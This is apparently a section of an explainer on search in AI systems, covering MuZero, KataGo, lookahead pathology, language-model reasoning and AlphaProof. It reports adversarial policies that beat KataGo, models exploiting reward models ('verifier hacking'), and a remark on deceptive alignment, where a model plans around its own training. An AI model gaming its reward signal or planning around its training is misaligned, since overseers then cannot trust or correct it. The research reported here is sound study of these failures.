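The 2019 argument assumes that programmers write the search and training supplies only the objective. AlphaZero roughly fits this assumption, because its Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the exact rules of the game to work out where each move leads. Few tasks outside board games have exact rules that a program can use this way. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, runs nearly the same search but has to learn where each move leads.

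*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) identifies three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: producing the next position, excluding illegal moves and recognising the end of the game. MuZero's search receives only a list of legal moves for the current real position, so deeper in the tree it can try illegal moves or continue after checkmate. This is mostly harmless because the network quickly learns in training to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its games, and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

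### Searching through hidden states

MuZero's network consists of three learned functions:

- The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last 32 screen images of a video game, into a hidden state. This is a large set of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
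- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

The root of the search tree is the hidden state for the current observation. MCTS selects moves by almost the same rule as in AlphaZero. When it reaches a move it has not tried, it runs the dynamics function once to get a new hidden state and the prediction function once to evaluate that state.

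Suppose that the search in a video game tries moving left and then firing. The dynamics function predicts 0 points for the first action and 10 for the second, and the prediction function values the resulting hidden state at another 50. MuZero multiplies rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so this simulation gives moving left a value of

0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.7

The rewards and the final value are all predictions, even if the simulation reaches the end of the game.

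### Training without matching observations

To train the network, the program takes a stretch of a game it has already played and converts the first observation into a hidden state. It then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions it really took. At the start and after each step, it compares the network's predictions with its records of the game:

- The predicted reward should match the reward it received.
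- The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari games, it should match the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.
- The move probabilities should match the visit counts from the search at that point in the real game.

The loss adds up these errors over all six points, along with a penalty for large weights:

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + k · (sum of the squared weights)

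MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a hidden state with the real position, so after three simulated chess moves the hidden state need not record where the pieces are, as long as the predictions are right. The network therefore does not have to model irrelevant detail, such as the background of a video game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

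### More places for optimisation to form

Training now supplies much more than the objective:

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which branch to explore | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Averaging values and choosing a move from visit counts | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Consequences of a move | Hand-written rules | Learned |
| Legal moves and endings within the tree | Hand-written rules | Learned |
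| First guess at good moves | Learned | Learned |
| Value of a position | Learned | Learned |

The dynamics function is a new place where training might produce something like a search. Its hidden states must help predict which moves a full search would favour up to five moves later, so training rewards it for computing something about good play as well as the consequences of moves. In Go, MuZero did slightly better than AlphaZero, although it used 16 blocks of layers per evaluation instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the tree may store earlier computation, so that each use of the dynamics function builds on it and deepens the analysis. Following a line of ten moves applies the function ten times, with each output becoming the next input, which provides some of the repetition that a single pass through a network lacks.

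Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a version of DRC, the network that learned to plan in Sokoban, as MuZero's dynamics function for that game. At every new simulated move, their hand-written search therefore called a network of a kind known to be capable of planning. They did not examine whether this network planned, and it may not have, since it had a search around it and different training targets.

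The learned model also makes the search harder to interpret. Programmers can still list the action sequences the search tried and the value it gave each one, but each value now applies to a hidden state rather than a board position. If a bad plan gets a high value, the network may have predicted the outcome correctly and overrated it, or it may have predicted an outcome that would never happen. Mikulik's main reason for hard-coding the search was access to the objective, but here programmers can access the score and still can't see clearly what is being scored.

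Hamrick and colleagues tried a partial remedy in five tasks by also training the network to reconstruct the observation from each hidden state. This made the model slightly more accurate and left performance about the same, so hidden states may be made somewhat readable with little loss of performance. But a reconstructed image shows only what the observation would look like, and the hidden state may contain other information that affects the value.

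AlphaZero's search cannot plan around its own training, which is a safeguard against deceptive alignment. This safeguard is weaker in MuZero because programmers do not decide what its hidden states represent. Facts about training would be useless in a model of chess, but a model of a much broader environment might represent them if they helped to predict reward.

### Planning helps mainly during training

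Hamrick and colleagues tested what the search contributes by removing it from different parts of the process. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and the control of simulated bodies. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero program gets 100. Some versions computed their training targets by looking only one step ahead instead of running the full search.

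| Full search for training targets | Search to choose moves in training | Search in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search therefore helps in training both by providing better targets and by leading the program into more useful situations. After training, most of the program's strength comes from the network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that MuZero played Atari games well when it followed its move probabilities without searching, and suggested that the network had internalised the benefits of search.

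The two large exceptions were Go, where the score without search during play fell to 55.5, and Acrobot, a task of swinging a double pendulum upright, where it fell to 32.6. MuZero's win rate in Go against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, it still solved 85% of levels without search, compared with 97% with search.

In most of these tasks, the finished network hardly needs the built-in search, so whatever computation the task requires must already happen in the network. This counts against the idea that built-in search makes internal search unnecessary. However, the network's computation might not be a search. Limiting the training search to two steps still gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go, and Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular tasks may not demand sophisticated reasoning.

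More search at play time did not reliably help either. In a test that excluded Go, the median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the 10 to 50 used in training. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator typically raised scores by only about 2 points, so errors in the model were not the only limit.

Replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, made performance collapse even with the true simulator. The breadth-first version ignored the network's move probabilities and picked the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the best-rated one did much worse than following the move probabilities. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value estimates are less reliable for actions the network seldom chooses. MCTS usually avoids this problem because the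 move probabilities steer it away from those actions.

### Plans that the program seldom tries

A model that predicts the right returns for a given set of policies is "value equivalent" for that set. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, the model generally has to be value equivalent for every deterministic policy, including ones the program has never followed. He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero's model comes to this in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

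For each sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted rewards with those from the real environment. The model was very accurate over short sequences, but its error grew with length, even for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. A search cannot easily discover a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that the policy will do badly.

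Searching harder can make such errors worse. Suppose 100 unfamiliar plans are each worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 75. A search that picks the plan with the highest estimate will almost always reject a familiar plan worth 60, even if the model values it correctly. Averaging values, as MCTS does, can reduce this effect but does not remove it.

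He and colleagues then tested planning by running MCTS with and without guidance from the learned move probabilities, using either the learned model or the true environment. Without guidance, search over the learned model worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. With guidance, it did better than the move probabilities alone in the pole and landing tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true environment, and it never did better in Breakout. The learned policy therefore saved time and also kept the search in regions where the model was accurate.

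This test was harder than normal play because Jinke He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, for up to 128 steps in the landing task, although training had covered only ten. MuZero did far better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times the search it had trained with, and it performed as well as AlphaZero's search over the exact rules. In Atari, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, which they attribute to a less accurate model. A learned model can evidently support a deep search when the task is regular and the learned policy is strong, but the search then depends on that policy, so it is a weak check on it.

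### When the environment changes

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8 × 8 maze with two walls, each with a gap at one end. After training, they moved one or both gaps. The search appears to have worked out the results of moves in the altered maze, so only the network was out of date. The network could not detect the change because its only input was the agent's coordinates.

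Standard AlphaZero did badly when both gaps moved to the opposite ends, even with a fairly large search budget. The network still assigned high values to squares near the old gap. Bumping into a wall left the agent in place without penalty, so the search could waste its simulations on repeated bumps. Each simulated step reduced the value by only 5%, so a plan with 14 bumps still kept about half of the original estimate.

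Ignoring the learned move probabilities helped in some mazes but not enough. Tamassia and Böhmer therefore made three changes to the search. They removed the exploration bonus, so the search followed its highest value estimates and built deeper trees. They kept the useful part of the tree after each real move instead of building a new one. They also blocked any simulated move that returned to a position already visited on the same path.

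Together, these changes produced nearly optimal routes in every altered maze, even with small budgets. Blocking loops had the largest effect. Without it, the agents scored close to zero in the two hardest tests at every budget tested, and even a tree of 512 positions did not extend past the obstacle. Reusing the tree and removing the exploration bonus helped mainly when the budget was small.

These repairs depend on accurate transitions. If MuZero had learned the old maze and its model did not include the new wall, its search could simulate walking through that wall. There would be no repeated position to block, and more simulations would repeat the mistake. Loops would also be harder to recognise, since two hidden states for the same position need not be identical. Tamassia and Böhmer also note that reusing the tree can accumulate errors when the model is inaccurate.

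Hamrick and colleagues came closer to this case by testing agents in unfamiliar mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. Search over the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the true simulator helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and performance did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. But even with the true simulator, these agents scored far below agents trained on the new type of maze, because their policy and value estimates had not generalised either.

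The search procedure runs unchanged in any environment, but this gives little assurance that it will choose well. A search over exact rules can in principle go deep enough to correct a wrong evaluation, as in KataGo's losses at Go, but a search over a wrong learned model needs new observations to correct the model. That limit would also apply to planning with a learned world model outside games, as Yann LeCun has proposed, where a program may have to act before it can detect the error.

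## KataGo: built-in search with a flawed learned evaluation

MuZero's search can go wrong because its model of the environment is wrong. KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero, avoids that problem because its Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the exact rules to compute the result of every move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but a program that loses to amateurs can beat it in nearly every game because its learned evaluation of positions is flawed.

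### Training an opponent to find the errors

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this opponent, or "adversary", by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary uses a modified MCTS that samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network. It therefore needs to be able to run that network on any position, but doesn't need access to the network's weights.

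An adversary with random weights would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Once it faced the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search from 1 visit per move (no search) to 131,072.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas. KataGo, estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5%, passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, but could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits per move.

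A hand-written rule against passing too early also stopped this attack completely. The rule created a smaller weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is correct.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A moderate amount of search is not enough for the patched program to beat this adversary.

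### A ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it until KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save its stones with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring and the game.

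For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. To check that the ring itself was responsible, Wang and colleagues broke it by changing one or two stones, without changing the best move or the fate of any group. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically.

The adversary otherwise plays poorly and has a beginner's ranking on a public Go server. Its attack does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it had not played in training. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server.

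### How far more search helps

The adversary's win rate against the unpatched KataGo falls as KataGo searches more, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

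The researchers also tested KataGo on the last position it could still have won in each of ten lost games. With 1,600 visits it chose wrongly in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. It had lost these games to an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost while using a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

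The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of KataGo's games against the earlier version, the ring's capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. When the final version beat KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Two extra moves matter because the number of possible lines grows exponentially with depth. If there are five plausible moves at each step, there are 15,625 lines of six moves and 390,625 lines of eight, and a billion visits would not cover every line of 13. MCTS normally avoids having to search every line by concentrating on promising ones, but here the value estimates give it little reason to examine the dangerous line. Once the search reaches the capture, the rules remove the stones from the board and the evaluation corrects itself.

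### Choosing the best of many estimates

Picking the option with the highest estimated value favours overrated options, as in the example of MuZero's unfamiliar plans, and the effect grows with the number of options. If every option is truly worth 0 and the errors in the estimates are independent and standard normal, the highest estimate will average about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

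Selection is still useful when the options' true values differ. If those values vary as much as the errors do, the option with the highest estimate out of 100 will still be a good choice, but its estimate will be about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8.

A tree search can correct some of these errors because it keeps checking the moves with the highest estimates. Suppose a move worth 0 is first estimated at 3. The high estimate leads the search to visit the move more often, and each visit evaluates a new position further down the tree. If the next nine evaluations average 0, the move's average falls to 0.3 and the search switches to another move.

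This correction depends on the later evaluations being better than the first. If the network overrates every position along the line by 3, the average error stays at 3 however many positions the search visits. KataGo's ring is close to this case, because the misjudged group stays on the board until the capture.

The adversary's training also favoured positions that KataGo badly overrated. Rings are rare in normal games, so misjudging them had done KataGo little harm. But the adversary played about a million training games, and training reinforced whatever led to a win. A program's worst errors therefore matter far more against an opponent trained this way than against ordinary opponents, where its strength depends mostly on its typical errors.

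### When more search makes decisions worse

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but in some games it makes a program's decisions worse. Researchers discovered this effect, called look-ahead pathology, in minimax search in the 1980s. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in MCTS.

They studied artificial games in which every position is either won or lost with best play. In a winning position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses the win with probability γ, called the critical rate. Every move keeps the win when γ is 0, and only one does when γ is 1.

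Their theorem concerns the classical form of MCTS, which has no learned policy, in games where γ is 1. It states that a search of N positions will show pathology if its exploration constant c is at least

√(N³ / (2 log N))

even if it evaluates every position perfectly. For 1,000 positions, c would have to be about 8,500. Such a large constant makes the search practically ignore its value estimates and spread its visits evenly.

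Averaging causes the harm. The table covers a game with two moves in every position and γ equal to 1, in which the first player can win. It gives the share of positions that are won for the first player at each depth below a winning first move and below a losing one.

| Moves from the start | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
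| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The gap halves with every move, while the number of positions doubles. As an evenly spread search gets deeper, most of its average comes from positions that hardly distinguish the two moves. Minimax with perfect evaluations would not have this problem, because it does not average them.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran experiments with imperfect evaluations modelled on Stockfish's and search budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. Pathology occurred at much lower values of c than the theorem requires. With γ at 1, it appeared at every setting they tried. With γ at 0.9, it was clearest when there were many moves to choose from and c was high, and with γ at 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax was also susceptible.

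They estimated that the critical rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of a sample of chess positions. This does not show that MCTS gets worse at chess with more search, because the rate varies during a real game and they left tests in real games to future work. An AlphaZero-style search also has a learned policy to keep it from spreading its visits evenly. Pathology does not explain KataGo's losses, since KataGo loses less often when it searches more.

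### Attempts to repair the evaluation

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. They trained new adversaries against each, with these results:

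| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | – | 78% |

Training KataGo on known attacks made it much better at resisting them. After Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December version, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues took an older adversary and trained it for the equivalent of another 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training, and it beat the new version too. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, but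 did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The second repair alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon beat each adversary it trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, but the last adversary, which it had not trained against, still beat it. All these adversaries used rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside. A person who can defend against one variation can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo's training did not carry over as well. The repair also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original won 66% of games against the final version.

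The third repair tested an explanation from Wu. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to rings. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

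They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may give a program little incentive to explore such positions. They also cite a separate study in which ResTNet, a hybrid of the two network types, was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

### Can programmers find and correct the errors?

Mikulik argued that hard-coding the search gives programmers better access to the objective. KataGo partly supports his claim. Researchers could give its network any position, change a single stone, and compare the evaluation with what happened in the game. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring strongly changed the activity of a few channels in the network's 26th layer, and that retraining on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. They suggest trying to repair the network at these channels, but caution that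 the misjudgement may begin in earlier layers.

However, a test can only reveal a weakness if someone thinks of the right position. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professional players used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so most of the computation went into finding errors rather than correcting them. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that the priority is to find varied attacks with less computation.

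A learned evaluation is also unusually easy to test in Go, because the rules determine who won. If a learned score stands for something nobody can measure, programmers can still inspect and retrain it, but they have no reliable target to train it towards.

### A wrong evaluation without a learned optimiser

One could object that KataGo has the right objective and only makes bad predictions. When its search reaches the capture, KataGo picks moves to avoid it, which a program whose objective was to lose its stones would not do.

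But a search that stops before the end of the game aims for a high score from the network, and KataGo's search steers competently into lost positions that score well, like the route-finder that headed for red objects. The objection does identify an important difference. Deeper search can correct KataGo because a game of Go has a true result to reach. If the learned score were the only standard, searching further would just find options that score higher by the same faulty standard.

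KataGo's network could misjudge a ring whether it relies on a collection of heuristics or looks ahead internally, especially as its policy network learns from searches that use the same faulty evaluations. The losses are therefore not evidence that KataGo's training produced a learned optimiser, or that its built-in search prevented one. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that respond to rings, not for look-ahead. Researchers could test for look-ahead by adapting the patching experiments on Leela's network to see whether KataGo's choice of move depends on information about captures several moves later.

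## Language models: tree search outside the model and search in its text

A deeper search can correct KataGo's evaluation because the rules of Go eventually determine who has won. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually no such rule determines whether the result is good. Search can also occur in more places in a language model than in a Go network, because a language model reads what it has already written.

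### Three places for search

A search can run in a program that gets several possible next steps from the model, scores them and chooses which to continue, as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does in AlphaZero. A search can also take place in the model's written reasoning, when the model tries one approach, finds a problem and tries another before it answers. It can also take place in the hidden activations of a single pass, which is where researchers found look-ahead in Leela's network.

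| | Program that calls the model | Written reasoning | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the procedure | Programmers | Nobody, unless programmers designed examples for the model to imitate | Nobody; it arises in training |
| Is the objective visible? | Yes, as a score for each option | Partly; the text may contain evaluations, but other computations may have determined the answer | Only if researchers can find it with methods such as probing and patching |
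| Cost | Many calls to the model | One long answer, often thousands of tokens | None beyond the normal pass, which limits how much search can fit |

The 2019 proposal would put the search in the program, but a search that training produced in the model's text or activations could make the model a learned optimiser. Such a search can develop more easily in text, because a model that writes 5,000 tokens makes thousands of passes, and each can build on the results of earlier ones.

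### One chess model with two kinds of search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one language model, MAV, both for search run by an outside program and for search written out in the model's own text. MAV has 2.7 billion weights and learned only from written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position and lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from Stockfish in chess and from similar programs in Connect Four and Hex.

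MAV therefore replaces the rules, the policy network and the value network. It scores at least 99.5% on measures of how accurately it gives legal moves and new positions, even for randomly generated chess boards that would never occur in a real game. MuZero also learned where moves lead, but its hidden states have no fixed meaning. MAV writes each position as text, so programmers can see which board a score belongs to and check whether the move that led to it was legal.

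For external search, a hand-written MCTS program calls MAV at every new position and turns its win estimates into move probabilities. It gives most of the probability to the highest-rated moves and spreads a little evenly over all legal moves. The program relies on a game engine for the rules only in Hex. If MAV's output does not follow the required format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity so the search avoids it.

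To train MAV for internal search, Schultz and colleagues built search trees up to three levels deep, following the two to five best moves at each position, and labelled the positions with evaluations from game engines such as Stockfish. They wrote these trees out as text and trained MAV further on a mixture of the trees and its original data. Given a position and a requested depth and breadth, the resulting model writes out the tree, carries the values back to the root by minimax and outputs a move, all in one answer.

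External search made the model considerably stronger at chess:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

These estimates come from matches against Stockfish at different strengths. Stockfish's own ratings are for fast games, which MAV with MCTS would be too slow to play, so the differences between the estimates are more informative than their absolute levels. A lead of 286 points corresponds to scoring about 84% against the version without search.

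Internal search also improved play, and longer written trees improved it more. The largest trees that Schultz and colleagues tested followed four moves at each position to a depth of two, so they contained at most 20 positions below the root. In one example, the model initially rated the wrong move highest, but found the only winning move after following its three highest-rated moves one step further. The internal-search games stopped as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, so their ratings should not be compared with those from external search.

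The written search shows that a language model can carry out a tree search in its own text. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. But programmers designed the trees and the model learned to reproduce them, so the result does not show that training would produce such a search unprompted. In the external version, code computes the averages and picks the move, so the move always follows from the scores, whereas in the internal version the model could write a good tree and then name a move that does not follow from it.

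### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning worked instead. DeepSeek used it to train a large language model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, producing a first version called R1-Zero. A hand-written rule rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in a set format, but did not specify how to reason.

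R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer because it began to check its work, go back and try alternatives. On mathematics competitions held in 2024, the finished R1 solved 61.8% of problems using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason this way, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

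This is probably the clearest case of a widely used system in which training, not a programmer, produced something like a search. To test whether the model had learned this from the output of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the training on a smaller model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first such reasoning model. The smaller model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary instruction-trained version. Training may still have strengthened a pattern that the model had learned from people, who also write down false starts and corrections.

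It is less clear whether R1 is a learned optimiser. When the model substitutes a possible solution into an equation and discards it because the two sides differ, the text contains both an option and the standard for rejecting it. In other answers, the text may give no reason for preferring one approach to another.

In the MCTS experiment, DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into steps and used a previously trained value model to guide a search over those steps. It then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. DeepSeek hoped to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero does, but ran into two problems.

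One problem was the number of options. A chess program might have 900 ways to play the next two moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million ways to write the next two tokens. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but the search could then end with a mediocre answer because it never tried the start of a better one.

The other was the value model, which guides every step, so its mistakes directly affect the answers. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could score partial answers finely enough, and could not reproduce with text the steady improvement that self-play brings to a Go program's value network.

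DeepSeek also tried process reward models, networks that judge each step of a solution. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and that a language model trained against such a network learns to exploit the network's errors. The company cautions that its failures do not rule out building good reasoning models with either method.

A hand-written procedure can still improve the results of a model that has learned to reason in its text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking the most common of many answers raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting is much simpler than tree search, but the paper suggests that MCTS could also complement long reasoning.

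### Search with an unreliable verifier

A verifier is a program or network that judges whether an answer, or part of one, is right. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested what happens when a search relies on a learned verifier. They used beam search, which is simpler than MCTS. The language model writes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program keeps the best few. One type of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

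They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search with the step-judging verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was behind when each produced 16, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, a harder set, search with the other verifier fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

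The verifier caused most of the failures. In searches guided by the outcome-predicting verifier, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the search discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such partial solution at each step. The chance that one survives ten steps is then only about 60%. If a single attempt without search succeeds 10% of the time, search does far better than one attempt, but nine independent attempts have a 61% chance of including a right answer, and 32 have a 97% chance. Widening the search helps only if it makes the verifier less likely to discard all the partial solutions that could succeed.

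The search did worst on the hardest MATH problems, where people would most want its help. At 32 solutions, it trailed repeated sampling by 23.9 points on these problems, and by 32.8 points when the training data left out problems of that difficulty.

This comparison favours repeated sampling, because a user with 32 answers still has to find the right one. It also mainly shows that search discards good answers, rather than that it selects bad answers the verifier overrates. The second failure comes from selecting the highest of many estimates, as in KataGo's losses. DeepSeek saw a similar problem in training, where learned reward models proved vulnerable to exploitation, so it used hand-written rules to reward R1-Zero's reasoning.

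Image generation provides a closer example. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) uses the term "verifier hacking" for search that overfits to its verifier's biases. A search guided by a beauty score may produce an image that misses details of the request, while one guided by how well the image matches the request may produce an uglier image. In both cases the search finds images that score well, but the score leaves out part of what the user wanted.

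### AlphaProof and a reliable test of success

Formal mathematics avoids much of this difficulty. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, which combines a network of 3 billion weights with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

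The tree consists of proof states, each listing what is known and what remains to be proved. The network suggests tactics (commands that each advance the proof one step) and estimates how much work remains. The search runs these tactics in Lean, which computes the new state or rejects the tactic. Since a tactic can be almost any text, the program samples a limited number from the network and samples more along promising paths.

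Programmers also defined the objective. Each tactic subtracts 1 point, so AlphaProof looks for short proofs. If a goal splits into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, its value is −7, not −10, because only the longest branch counts. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to favour splits into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's value estimates are learned and can be wrong, as KataGo's are. A wrong estimate may waste computation or make the search miss a proof, but it cannot make a false proof pass, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. DeepSeek's value model had no such check on the intermediate steps it judged. Errors can still enter when ordinary mathematics is translated into Lean, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three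 of the five problems outside geometry, and another program solved the geometry problem. Their combined score equalled a silver medallist's.

More search helped, but it was expensive. The table gives the share of problems solved for different amounts of computation, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
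|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching for 360 times as long solved another 10 to 12% of the problems. In the last two rows, AlphaProof generated many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them with the same search-based method. This training used far more computation than the 12-hour search, so the table does not show that it is a better use of the same amount of computation. AlphaProof needed this extra training for all three of its IMO solutions, and it took two to three days per problem.

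### Tree search as a source of training signals

Developers can use search to find better training examples instead of keeping it in the finished system. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had almost stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning.

DeepSearch builds a tree of reasoning steps for each hard mathematics problem and checks the final answers. It scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones −1, then passes credit back to the steps that led to them. If it finds no correct answer, it trains the model on the incorrect solution in which the model was most confident, on the theory that confident mistakes reveal systematic errors. This worked better than training on a random incorrect solution.

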